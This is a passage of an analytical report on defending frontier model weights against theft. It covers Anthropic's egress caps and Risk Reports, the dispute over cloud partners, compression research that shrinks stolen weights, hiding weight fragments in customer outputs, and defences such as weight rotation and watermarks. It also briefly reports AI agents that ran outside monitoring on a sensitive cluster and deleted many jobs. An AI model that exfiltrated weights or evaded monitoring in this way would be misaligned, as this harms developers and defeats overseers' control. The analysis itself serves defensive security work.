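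Greenblatt agreed that employees might account for a high share of all output, but expected the total to stay manageable if the developer took some care with things like large server logs. If the total became unmanageable, the developer could have approved researchers use machines in an intermediate data centre next to the one that holds the weights, and cap the data leaving both. Researchers could then run tests, search logs and draw graphs in the intermediate data centre, and take out only the results.

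The connection between the two buildings can be much faster than the one to the outside. Suppose the developer allows 5 TB a day between the buildings and 10 GB a day from the intermediate centre to the outside. A thief could copy a 5 TB model into the intermediate centre in a day, but would need another 500 days to get it out. Greenblatt accepts that the arrangement does not prevent the model from being copied into the intermediate centre. But the developer still owns the machines holding the copy, and could limit the number of AI chips there or the speed of the links between them, depending on what the researchers need.

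Employees' use of AI has grown a lot since that exchange. Pichai said Google's internal developer tools were processing more than three trillion tokens a day in May 2026, up from half a trillion in March. If a tenth of those were output, the tools were writing 1.2 TB of text a day. At OpenAI, researchers now run coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company's heaviest users use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day (The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026)).

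Prices give a rough ceiling on how much text that is. Adi (2026), in *OpenAI API pricing in 2026*, lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens, so $7,000 buys at most 140 million tokens, or 560 MB of plain text. A hundred people spending that much could produce 56 GB a day, more than the 41 GB cap that would make a 5 TB theft take as long as the median espionage case. The true figure for Astra is lower because some of the money pays for input tokens, but a cheaper model would produce more text for the same price. Researchers' use is also growing, and six more months at the rate Emberson measured at API prices in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* would multiply it by 64.

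At these volumes, a developer that wants a tight cap almost has to keep its agents' work next to the model. Greenblatt thought the data for many types of research never needs to leave the local network. Greenblatt also suggested offering outside customers the same arrangement and subsidising heavy users who can do their work in the adjacent data centre.

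## Anthropic's egress controls under its ASL-3 standard

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit how much data could leave the systems holding its weights. The limits were part of ASL-3, the set of protections it activated for the release of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that the model needed these protections but could no longer rule it out, so it activated them as a precaution.

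### What the standard required

ASL-3 comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It consists of a Deployment Standard, which covers misuse of a model through Anthropic's own service, and a Security Standard, which covers theft. The Security Standard required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and listed the types of attackers this included.

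| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Criminal hackers, hacktivists, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it, and insiders working for a state |

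Anthropic left out the strongest states because it expected testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. It added the exclusion of insiders later, on 14 May 2025, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It activated ASL-3 the same month. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a request worded to get past the safeguards) than from theft by one of a few employees.

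The standard's scope affects how tight a cap has to be. Suspected state spies carried out the year-long intrusions attributed to APT1 and the BRICKSTORM group, but the standard does not cover a state that singles out Anthropic. With a cap of 357 GB a day, stealing a 5 TB file would take longer than the median intrusion of 2025 lasted. Outlasting the median espionage case would require a cap of 41 GB a day. Anthropic could therefore argue that a cap almost nine times higher than the one needed against spies meets its standard, although the corporate espionage teams that are in scope may also be patient.

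The standard's text does not mention egress limits. It required Anthropic to map the threats, adopt recognised security frameworks, plan audits, and document how models would stay protected on other companies' machines. For perimeters and access, it listed broad categories such as physical security, encryption and cloud security. It did give a figure for staffing, stating that 5 to 10 percent of employees should work on security (the actual share was 5.2 percent). The egress controls appear only in the report on how Anthropic implemented the standard. Anthropic could have removed them and still complied, as long as its other measures gave enough protection.

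### What Anthropic disclosed in May 2025

Anthropic highlighted four of its more than 100 new measures, listing egress controls first. The other three followed the practice of other security-conscious organisations: requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, limiting employees' devices to approved software, and reviewing code changes more strictly. Anthropic called the egress controls "preliminary" and described them as more unusual and experimental. Its public announcement described them as the control most specific to protecting weights.

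To limit outbound data, Anthropic's engineers had to find out what was leaving the company's internal systems and why. The first benefit Anthropic reported was that this work improved their ability to detect and respond to intruders, which did not depend on the cap being low. For example, if a team sets a limit and a nightly backup then fails, the team has found a route that a thief could have used. Greenblatt's bound fails if even one route is uncounted, so engineers have to map the routes before they can calculate how long a theft would take.

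Anthropic expected that "over time" its rate limits would become low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. This implies that the limits of May 2025 were not yet that low. The company also planned to use the traffic counts to detect theft. When unusual bandwidth suggests a theft, its security systems can block the suspicious traffic, so the limits only need to slow the thief until then.

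The third benefit was preparation for air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep weights on such networks, and it called egress controls a step in that direction. A company that has already cut its outbound traffic to a small, known flow has much less to change when it disconnects completely.

Anthropic did not publish the size of the cap, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. It described the boundary only as "secure computing environments where AI model weights reside", which leaves open whether one limit covers the whole company or each site has its own, and whether researchers' clusters are inside the boundary. Its next steps included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so it has some exceptions, but it did not list them, and the phrase refers to its controls in general rather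 than to egress specifically.

Anthropic has a fair reason to keep the number secret, since a thief who knows the alarm threshold can send data just below it. Whether there are exceptions, and where, is even more sensitive, because a single uncapped connection would defeat the whole measure. But the secrecy also means that the public cannot verify how strong the control is.

It is not known whether Anthropic has lowered its limits since then, and growing traffic creates pressure to raise them. If Anthropic's outbound text grew as fast as Google's API volume, keeping the same headroom would have required the cap to more than quadruple in about a year, unless the company compressed the text or kept more of it internal.

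### Egress in the 2026 policy and Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3 no longer defines future levels of protection by lists of required controls, which the company had found "overly rigid". Instead, a developer should make a strong argument that its protections are good enough against particular kinds of attacker. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, does not mention egress. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls", and leaves the details to its Risk Reports.

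The policy creates an indirect commitment on egress by requiring Anthropic to keep its practices in line with what it describes in a Risk Report, or to track and report noteworthy changes. Anthropic should therefore tell the public if it switches the egress controls off. But if it doubled the cap, the published description would still be accurate, and the company could decide that the change was not noteworthy.

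The February 2026 Risk Report again lists egress controls first, this time among ten items. Anthropic no longer calls them preliminary and describes them as "network-level restrictions", which suggests the stronger arrangement, with the limiter on the network rather than on the servers it restricts. The one-sentence entry gives no figure.

Nothing in the egress entry is marked as redacted. The nearby redactions are a passage about the second person's approval and an entire appendix, including its title. Anthropic attributes both to public safety. It later adopted a rule that it must disclose every redaction, and said the February report already complied. Anthropic therefore seems to have written a short egress entry rather than cut a longer one.

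Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review, the section on weight security again lists ten controls, including egress bandwidth limits. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six, so it is unclear whether the egress limits have one. The number of caveats has increased since February, which could mean that the controls have more gaps or that Anthropic now records them more thoroughly.

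An incident that the blogger describes shows why unlisted exceptions matter. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's outside contractors for human feedback used its models without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges in that time. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have caught, so nobody noticed the gap for eleven months. A similar mistake with an egress cap would exempt a connection from both the limit and the count of outbound data.

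In the other incident, AI agents were running outside Anthropic's monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff learned about the agents. Slowly copying weights would cause no noticeable damage, so the company would have to find the theft in its records, and in this case it had no monitoring records.

Anthropic's protections still aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks, and according to rud.is, the company says no frontier developer can currently stop them. It also expects protection to get harder, because its models run on a growing number of machines at providers whose security varies, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. Theft also becomes more attractive as Anthropic makes a model's abilities harder to copy by other means. For example, it now has a smaller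 model rewrite some of the text that Fable 5 produces between steps of a task, so that rivals learn less by training on it.

Few outsiders can check the redacted caveats. Under the policy, at least 200 employees see the complete report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for an outside review, but thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August edition.

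The August report also describes "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic intends to use only internally. Its weights may be easier to protect because they never have to sit in the data centres that serve customers. Anthropic can keep fewer copies, and a cap on outbound data around them only has to leave room for research traffic.

### Experiments with isolated networks

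Anthropic's plans for stronger security are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with target dates. In February 2026 the company promised to start one to three "moonshot" security projects and listed candidates, now archived in its *Previous goals* (2026). One was a small mock research environment with isolated networks, matching physical security, and a few limited remote connections that the company calls "green lines". Another was a pilot in which everyone, including researchers and the people who train models, would use the models through an API and never handle the raw weights.

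The API idea would make a cap much easier to keep, because researchers who need only a model's answers could work on machines outside the boundary, and mostly text would cross it. Some research needs the numbers inside the model, and that work would have to stay inside the boundary or get an exception. Anthropic did not choose this project in the first round. In April it picked the mock environment and a method for checking that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights.

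In May, the company moved the deadline for the mock environment's first phase from 15 May to 30 September to free people for more ordinary security improvements. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the Roadmap's update log that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which it estimates powerful AI may arrive.

The update of 19 October 2026 was more positive. Anthropic had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity, but it published no figure. It had listed the controls it would need and begun adding them to its working systems. It had not built the physical protections, because it gave other work priority. It also planned to move some inference systems, which run finished models, into isolated environments "in the near future".

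An isolated inference system still has to receive questions and return answers, so it needs at least one connection to the outside. But it has far fewer such connections than a general corporate network, and the developer knows all of them, so a cap is much easier to enforce. Such isolation may be how Anthropic's egress limits eventually become as tight as it hoped in 2025.

The October Roadmap does not mention egress in its main goals or its log of updates. Anthropic redacts parts of the public version, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, so the full version may contain an egress target. The most relevant public goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In October the company added the physical security of data centres and the security of the platforms its software runs on to that goal, because it is building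 more data centres of its own.

### The dispute over cloud partners

Until Anthropic runs most of its models in its own buildings, its weights also sit on machines that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this broke the ASL-3 standard. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* appeared on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. The argument runs as follows:

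1. The standard puts corporate espionage teams in scope, and does not exempt those of Anthropic's cloud partners.
2. Claude is available in many regions of the partners' clouds, so copies of its weights are probably in many ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give such a team physical access to the machines, and could have the access logs altered.
4. A server has to decrypt the weights in order to use them, and a competent team with unlimited physical access could read them from its memory.

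Habryka thought a theft of this kind was unlikely. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected that Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attackers and was probably not providing it.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named. He would not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton added by email that the 14 May 2025 change addressed the concern because it excluded sophisticated insiders.

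Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy and doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their own customers. The two then argued about whether a cloud provider's executive can be an "insider" at Anthropic. Karnofsky later wrote that he considered partners' staff in scope if they could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic seemed to him well protected against them.

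Habryka's reading fits the standard's wording better than Anthropic's. The standard defines a sophisticated insider in a footnote to the words "internal employees", which few readers would take to include an executive at Amazon. Anthropic's reading is possible, because the definition refers to people with access to "systems that process model weights", which could describe a provider's staff. The February 2026 Risk Report repeated the phrase without settling the question.

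The technical question is harder to judge from outside. One commenter pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can log in and read a customer's data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. He also cited an Anthropic paper listing the measures data centres would need to resist them, most of which were not yet standard practice. Clinton's assurance may rest on arrangements he cannot describe. In 2025 Anthropic required outside hosts to have controls equivalent to its own. Its nine examples included audit logging and protection against insider threats but not egress limits, though the list was not meant to be complete.

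### What a cap can do inside a partner's data centre

An egress cap does not protect against the theft Habryka describes if the thieves copy the weights onto their own equipment and carry it out of the building. Protecting against this requires cameras and searches, hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the chips are using them, or moving the weights to buildings the developer controls.

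A cap works against network theft only if the thieves can't change it. In a rented data centre, the provider usually owns the switches and cables. An executive who can have the access logs altered can presumably also have a limit raised or some traffic sent around it. Anthropic could reduce this risk by running the limiter on its own sealed equipment next to the servers, but that equipment would still be in the provider's building.

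A cap is much more useful against someone with less power, such as a technician who has stolen a password or a criminal who has broken into the provider from outside. Such attackers may control the servers without controlling the network, and would then have to send the weights through the limiter. At the end of his essay, Habryka said he believed, though not confidently, that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Google's or Amazon's and that hosting Claude there might let in a wider range of attackers. The criminals who robbed Fireworks AI in October 2026 also came in through an outside cloud provider.

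Attackers could still take advantage of the number of copies of the weights. If a provider runs Claude at 30 sites, each with its own cap of 10 GB a day, an intruder with access to one site needs 500 days to take 5 TB. An intruder who has reached the provider's central management system could take a different piece from each site, 300 GB a day in total, and finish in 17 days. The developer can prevent this by capping the total outbound data across all sites, which requires the providers to share their counts or let the developer do the counting.

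### Destination lists and rate caps at other developers

Other developers also commit to protecting their weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that every policy it examined includes a promise to secure weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves, which developers can keep in different ways. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its research environment allows outbound traffic only to a predefined list of internet destinations. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets levels of weight protection using RAND's scale, with higher levels for more capable models.

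Unlike a cap, a list of approved destinations restricts where data can go but not how much can leave. It stops a thief from sending weights straight to their own server. But if the thief takes over an approved destination, or the list includes a public storage service where anyone can open an account, the whole file can leave at full speed. A rate cap slows the thief whatever the destination. The two work well together because a short list leaves fewer connections to count, and a cap limits the damage if an approved destination is unsafe.

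## The weight compression study: how much smaller a thief can make the file

A thief can compress the weights to send less data, so a developer choosing a cap needs to know how much smaller the file could be. Brown and Mazeika, in the 2024 workshop paper *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, put the compression factor at up to 16 with little loss of quality. Brown, Rivera and colleagues expanded that work in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) and put the factor at 16 to 100. Their measurements support a factor of about 14 for a small model stored at 16 bits per weight. For a frontier model already stored at 8 or 4 bits per weight, a factor of 2 to 7 is more likely.

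### Why a thief can compress further than a developer

Developers save money by lowering the precision of a model's weights, which is called quantisation. The chips read the weights repeatedly as the model generates text, so unpacking them must take almost no time. But a thief unpacks the file only once and can spend days on it. The thief can also repair some of the damage from compression by training the unpacked model further, and doesn't have to compress it again afterwards.

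Brown and colleagues compressed the weights by giving groups of them shared short codes, so the average can fall below one bit per weight. They then repaired the unpacked models by training them on public text and public examples of instructions and answers. For the smaller of their two main models, this took one billion tokens, about 0.014 percent of the seven trillion in the original training. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training, so the repaired models' abilities came from the compressed weights.

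### What the experiments found

The two main models were Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, open models with about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The baseline was AQLM, a 2024 method for compressing models in everyday use. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent. It also gives the loss on C4, a collection of web text. The loss is lower when a model predicts the text better.

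| Model | Bits per weight | Factor from 16 bits | MMLU, new method | MMLU, AQLM | Loss, new method | Loss, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 | | 3.28 | |
| | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 3.33 | 3.65 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9 | 23.5 | 3.69 | 6.39 |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4 | 24.1 | 4.27 | 8.49 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 | | 2.55 | |
| | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 2.81 | 2.74 |
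| | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 | 60.3 | 3.16 | 3.28 |
| | 1.52 | 10.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 | 3.22 | 3.37 |

The paper's claim of 16-fold compression without reduced performance is based on its 1.15-bit result, which is actually 13.9-fold compression. The exam score fell by only 1.6 points, but the loss rose by 0.41, meaning the model gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average. At 7.9-fold compression, both measures worsened only slightly.

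The larger model did worse, losing 22 points at 10.5 times compression, almost half of its lead over guessing. Its repair used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model received, so the result doesn't show whether the larger model was harder to compress or less thoroughly repaired.

AQLM is also a dated baseline. *BTC-LLM* (2025) describes a method meant for running models that performs about as well at 0.8 to 0.9 bits per weight as at 1.11 bits. This narrows the thief's advantage over ordinary compression, but it doesn't help the defender, because the thief can use the newer method too. Even so, *BiSCo-LLM* (2026) still describes compression to 2 bits per weight or below as substantially harder than compression to 3 or 4.

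### The factors of 100 and 160

The paper's largest compression factor is 160, for Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, at 0.1 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues lacked the computing resources to fully evaluate the compressed Llama models. They measured only the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the original and decompressed weights, and found it very low.

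There is good reason to doubt that this would give a working model. If weights behaved like independent random numbers from a bell curve, 0.1 bits per weight could capture at most 13 percent of their variance, a limit set by information theory. A faithful copy at that size would be possible only if the weights had a great deal of hidden structure. The error could also look small because the weights are small numbers, since dividing every weight by ten divides the squared error by a hundred. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed version of Moonshot's Kimi K3, comes with an error measure that corrects for this and rises from 0.18 at 3 bits to 0.45 at 2 bits.

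Brown and colleagues tested quality at very low precision on the Pythia models, a family of small research models. In the text, they say quality starts to fall steeply at around 0.1 bits per weight, but in the caption to the same results, they say this happens at 0.5 to 0.6 bits for the smallest model and that the trend is less clear for the larger ones.

*On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the limit is 1.58 bits per weight, enough for three possible values. That limit may not apply to a thief, who can unpack the weights and return them to full precision before repairing the model. Compression by a factor of 100 remains possible, but nobody has shown a model that was still useful after it.

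### Weights that are already at 8 or 4 bits

All these factors are measured from 16 bits per weight, but developers may already run their frontier models at 8 or 4. A thief who can get down to 1.15 bits per weight shrinks a 16-bit file by a factor of 13.9, an 8-bit file by 7.0 and a 4-bit file by 3.5. A 4-bit starting point is realistic. According to NVIDIA, which hosts Kimi K3, Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward.

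Unsloth, which makes software for running large models on smaller machines, has compressed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 further. Its smallest version is 594 GB, or about 1.7 bits per parameter. That is 9.4 times smaller than a 16-bit version would be, but only 2.6 times smaller than the 1.56 TB version Moonshot distributes. The 594 GB version picks the same most likely next token as the original 79 percent of the time. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, is 2.58, compared with 1.46 for the original. An 861 GB version, 1.8 times smaller than Moonshot's, matches the original's most likely token 90 percent of the time.

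Unsloth did no repair training and needed a file that runs at a reasonable speed, so a thief could probably compress the model further. The compression method also matters a great deal. Unsloth found that another group's 619 GB version had a perplexity of 54.56, far worse than that of Unsloth's own smaller file.

The table applies each reading to a 5 TB file. The last column gives the cap that would make the transfer last 393 days, the average time intruders stayed in victims' networks in the BRICKSTORM espionage campaign.

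| Reading | Factor | Data to send | Time at 100 GB a day | Cap for a 393-day theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 5,000 GB | 50 days | 12.7 GB a day |
| As in Unsloth's smallest Kimi K3 | 2.6 | 1,904 GB | 19 days | 4.8 GB a day |
| 1.15 bits, from a 4-bit file | 3.5 | 1,438 GB | 14 days | 3.7 GB a day |
| 1.15 bits, from an 8-bit file | 7.0 | 719 GB | 7 days | 1.8 GB a day |
| 1.15 bits, from a 16-bit file | 13.9 | 359 GB | 3.6 days | 0.9 GB a day |
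| The paper's 100 times | 100 | 50 GB | 12 hours | 0.13 GB a day |
| The paper's 160 times | 160 | 31 GB | 7.5 hours | 0.08 GB a day |

A developer with 5 TB of weights at 8 bits should plan for a thief to compress them by a factor of about 7. A patient thief could then steal the weights in less than two months under a cap that was meant to make the theft take 13. If the factor of 100 proved achievable, the cap would have to be so low that hardly any useful service could run under it.

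### From small models to frontier models

Frontier models have perhaps a thousand times as many parameters as the Qwen models, and research suggests that quantisation could damage them either more or less. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports 268 experiments in which the error from low precision fell with model size and rose with the amount of training data. Those models adapted to low precision during training, whereas a thief compresses a finished model. But earlier work on finished models also found that more training data makes the damage worse.

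The two Qwen models were trained on an unusual amount of data for their size. Qwen2-1.5B had seven trillion tokens, or about 4,700 per parameter, against 20 under the Chinchilla rule. A frontier model is larger and likely to have far fewer tokens per parameter, so on this evidence it should be easier to compress than Qwen2-1.5B, which is bad for defenders. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) casts doubt on whether the amount of data is what makes compression more damaging. In the open models it examined, the damage jumped when the developer lowered the learning rate (the size of each training step) near the end of training, however much data the model had seen. If so, how well a frontier model can be compressed depends partly on details of its training that outsiders don't know.

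The repair may also work less well on a frontier model. Much of a frontier model's value lies in long tasks such as programming, which developers teach with private data and expensive practice. Brown and colleagues repaired their models with public text and tested them on a multiple-choice exam and on predicting web pages. A model could recover its score on such tests and still fail halfway through a day-long software task. The thief would also need enough computing power to train a model with trillions of parameters, if only briefly. That is a real obstacle for a criminal group, though not much of one for a state.

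### The paper's model of a theft

Brown and colleagues imagine an intruder who already controls a server that runs the model. The developer inspects all outgoing traffic, so the intruder cannot send the weights openly. The intruder instead hides pieces of them in answers to fake customers. With compression written as a factor, as elsewhere in these calculations, the length of the theft in days is

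**T = M / (c × E × N × s)**

and the chance of finishing undetected is **(1 − p)^T**, where

- M is the size of the weights, taken as 3.6 TB (1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, their rough estimate for GPT-4);
- c is the compression factor, taken as 32;
- E is the data each customer receives per day;
- N is the number of fake customers, at most 200,000 out of 100 million;
- s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data, at most 0.1;
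- p is the chance of detection on any one day, taken as 0.1 percent.

The results depend heavily on what the customers receive. In the lightest case each gets ten pages of text a day. The others add one image, then half an hour of speech, then half an hour of video. The paper's upper values for N and s give these results:

| Daily output per customer | Hidden data per day | Time, uncompressed | Time at 32 times | Chance of success, before and after |
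|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2%, 83% |
| Text and an image | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89%, 99.6% |
| Also speech | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours | 99.4%, over 99.9% |
| Also video | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes | over 99.9% in both cases |

The paper's headline claim that compression cuts a theft from months to days holds when the data leaves through text and an image. It assumes compression by a factor of 32, more than Brown and colleagues reached in their main tests. The smaller Qwen model had already lost 8 points when compressed 27.6 times. With 13.9-times compression, a theft through text alone takes 432 days and succeeds 65 percent of the time.

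The assumed detection rate favors the thief. At 0.1 percent a day, half of all intruders would still be undetected after 693 days, while the median espionage case in Mandiant's 2025 investigations lasted 122 days. At a daily rate of 0.57 percent, which matches that median, the text-only theft succeeds 34 percent of the time with a compression factor of 32 and 9 percent of the time with a factor of 13.9. The paper acknowledges that a fixed rate does not account for how much the thief is doing. The paper also leaves out the work of compressing the weights, which has to happen on the developer's own machines and could expose the intruder.

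Most of the delay in this model comes from the inspection. Text for 100 million customers totals 3 TB a day, and the thief can use 0.02 percent of it. A thief who could fill the whole connection with undisguised weights would finish in 1.2 days without compressing anything. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend strict upload limits in addition to inspection, and suggest generating images and speech on separate servers.

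### Making the weights harder to compress

Compression exploits patterns in the weights, so a developer can try to remove them. Brown and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 million more tokens with a penalty equal to the sum of the squared covariances between different rows of each weight matrix, which is zero when no row helps to predict another. The model's training loss stayed the same, and the compressed file had to be 3 to 10 percent larger for the same error.

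That is a poor tradeoff, because it would add only 5 to 17 hours to a seven-day theft. Brown and colleagues describe the gain as modest and noisy, though it was most consistent at the low precisions a thief would want.

### Changing the weights so that stolen pieces do not fit

Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same model. Suppose a model uses two numbers only by multiplying them together. It works equally well with 6 and 4 or with 3 and 8, since both pairs give 24. If the developer switches from the first pair to the second overnight, a thief who copies the 6 on Monday and the 8 on Tuesday gets 48 instead of 24. Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, proposed in 2023 that developers keep switching between equivalent sets of weights during a theft. If the weights change every hour, a thief who needs 50 days ends up with pieces of 1,200 versions.

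Brown and colleagues studied the idea for attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. These layers depend on the product of two tables of weights, so the developer can multiply one table by a random matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse without changing the output. Greenblatt's suggestion of shuffling neurons follows the same principle, but there are far more possible rotations than shuffles.

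The defence has a serious weakness, which Shlegeris also pointed out. Because the product never changes, a thief can use it to convert each version into nearly the same standard form before sending that version out. Brown and colleagues tried this on one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They placed the converted layer in a smaller model and made it useful again within tens of training steps. Recovering all the layers at once was much harder. They concluded that the defence is not enough by itself. Adding random noise to the weights increased the conversion error by nearly 50 percent, but it also lowered MMLU performance by 6 percent, and a skilled attacker could filter out the noise.

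Each time it changes the weights, the developer also has to wipe the chips' memory and load the new version. Rotating the attention layers of a model like Kimi K3 would protect only a small part of the file because, judging by the file's size, roughly 98 percent of the parameters are in the 4-bit expert layers. A developer could shuffle the neurons in those layers, but rotating the layers would require rounding their weights again. The defence also does not work against a thief who finds a backup that never changes.

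A new release changes the weights too, but pieces stolen from the old version may still be usable. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further and replacing some of its attention layers. A thief who had copied part of K3 might be able to take the rest from K3.1 Pro and fix the mismatches where the two parts meet.

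### Watermarks that trace a stolen copy

Brown and colleagues recommend watermarking most strongly, because it takes little compute and survived their test. The developer makes tiny changes to selected weights to encode a 128-bit message, such as the time and the server that copy was running on. Someone with the secret pattern can read the message from a stolen copy and work out where and when the theft happened. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single data-centre chip. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits had flipped, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message.

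The test was much gentler than the theft described in the same paper. Repairing the compressed Qwen2-1.5B took about 800 times as much training as the test did, and the thief would first have discarded most of the fine detail that holds the watermark. Brown and colleagues did not test the watermark against compression or deliberate removal. The developer would also need access to the stolen weights to read it, and a state running the model in its own buildings would never provide that. A watermark could help a developer whose model turns up on a public website find the server it came from, but it does not slow the theft.

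## The output compression study: lowering the cap without cutting service

If a thief can shrink the weights sevenfold, a developer has to lower the cap sevenfold for the theft to take as long. It can do that without turning customers away only if its legitimate output shrinks too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways of shrinking that output. Two of the paper's five authors work at Anthropic, which already caps its outbound data. The most dependable method cuts chat text to about 1.4 bits per token, down from 32 for plain text, without losing a character. The other two save more but change the text.

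### How arithmetic coding works

Greenblatt had suggested in the Redwood Research essay that developers compress output using a weaker model and arithmetic coding. The method needs a copy of this small model on each side of the boundary. The copy inside predicts each token of the finished answer from the tokens before it, and the better the prediction, the fewer bits the token takes.

The small model divides a line from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each possible first token, each as long as that token's probability. If the actual first token had a probability of 50 percent, the sender keeps that half of the line, say from 0 to 0.5. The model then divides this half among the possible second tokens in the same way. If the actual second token had a probability of 90 percent, the remaining stretch might run from 0 to 0.45. After the last token, the sender transmits one number inside the final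 stretch. The receiver's copy of the model divides the line identically, so the receiver can recover the tokens from the stretches the number falls in.

Pointing to a shorter stretch takes more digits. A token with probability p takes −log₂(p) bits, which is 1 bit at 50 percent, 0.15 bits at 90 percent and 6.6 bits at 1 percent. The two tokens in the example take 1.15 bits together. Fractions of a bit are possible because the sender rounds to a whole number of bits only once, at the end of the message, so ten tokens at 90 percent take about 1.5 bits in total.

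### Exact copies of chat text

Rinberg and colleagues used Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, as the predictor. They tested it mainly on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with language models. They sorted the conversations into 50 topics and trained an adapter for each of ten topics. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a model, here in predicting one kind of conversation.

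The paper gives compressed sizes as a fraction of 14.97 bits per token, the number of bits needed to pick one of Mistral's 32,000 tokens with no prediction. Without an adapter, the conversations shrank to 0.18 of that size, or 2.7 bits per token. With the right adapter, they shrank to 0.09, or about 1.35 bits. Relative to plain text, these are compression factors of about 12 and 24. The common compression program gzip reached 0.44 on the same conversations, or about 6.6 bits per token.

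Compression still works when the choice of adapter is imperfect. A router that saw only the user's prompt picked the right topic 55 percent of the time, but the text still shrank to 1.45 bits per token because even an adapter for the wrong topic helps. The sender could do better by trying all ten adapters on the finished answer and sending the number of the best one, which adds four bits per message.

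The gain from adapters depends on the kind of text. On Wikipedia articles, they reduced the compressed size by only 16 percent, from 2.6 to 2.2 bits per token. The paper concludes that chat text is about twice as compressible as Wikipedia, but it compares chat with adapters to Wikipedia without them. Without adapters, the two compress almost equally well. Chat topics probably repeat the same phrases and layouts more often, and an adapter can learn these.

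Greenblatt had hoped for 0.1 bits per token, but this method needs about fourteen times as many. A better predictor would narrow the gap only up to a point, because a model's word choices are partly random and the receiver needs some way to recover them.

### Shorter answers

A developer can reduce outbound data further by sending less text. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's largest model, solve 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 257 short Python tasks. They asked it to rewrite each solution as briefly as possible while keeping enough to work out the answer, and compressed the result with Mistral-7B.

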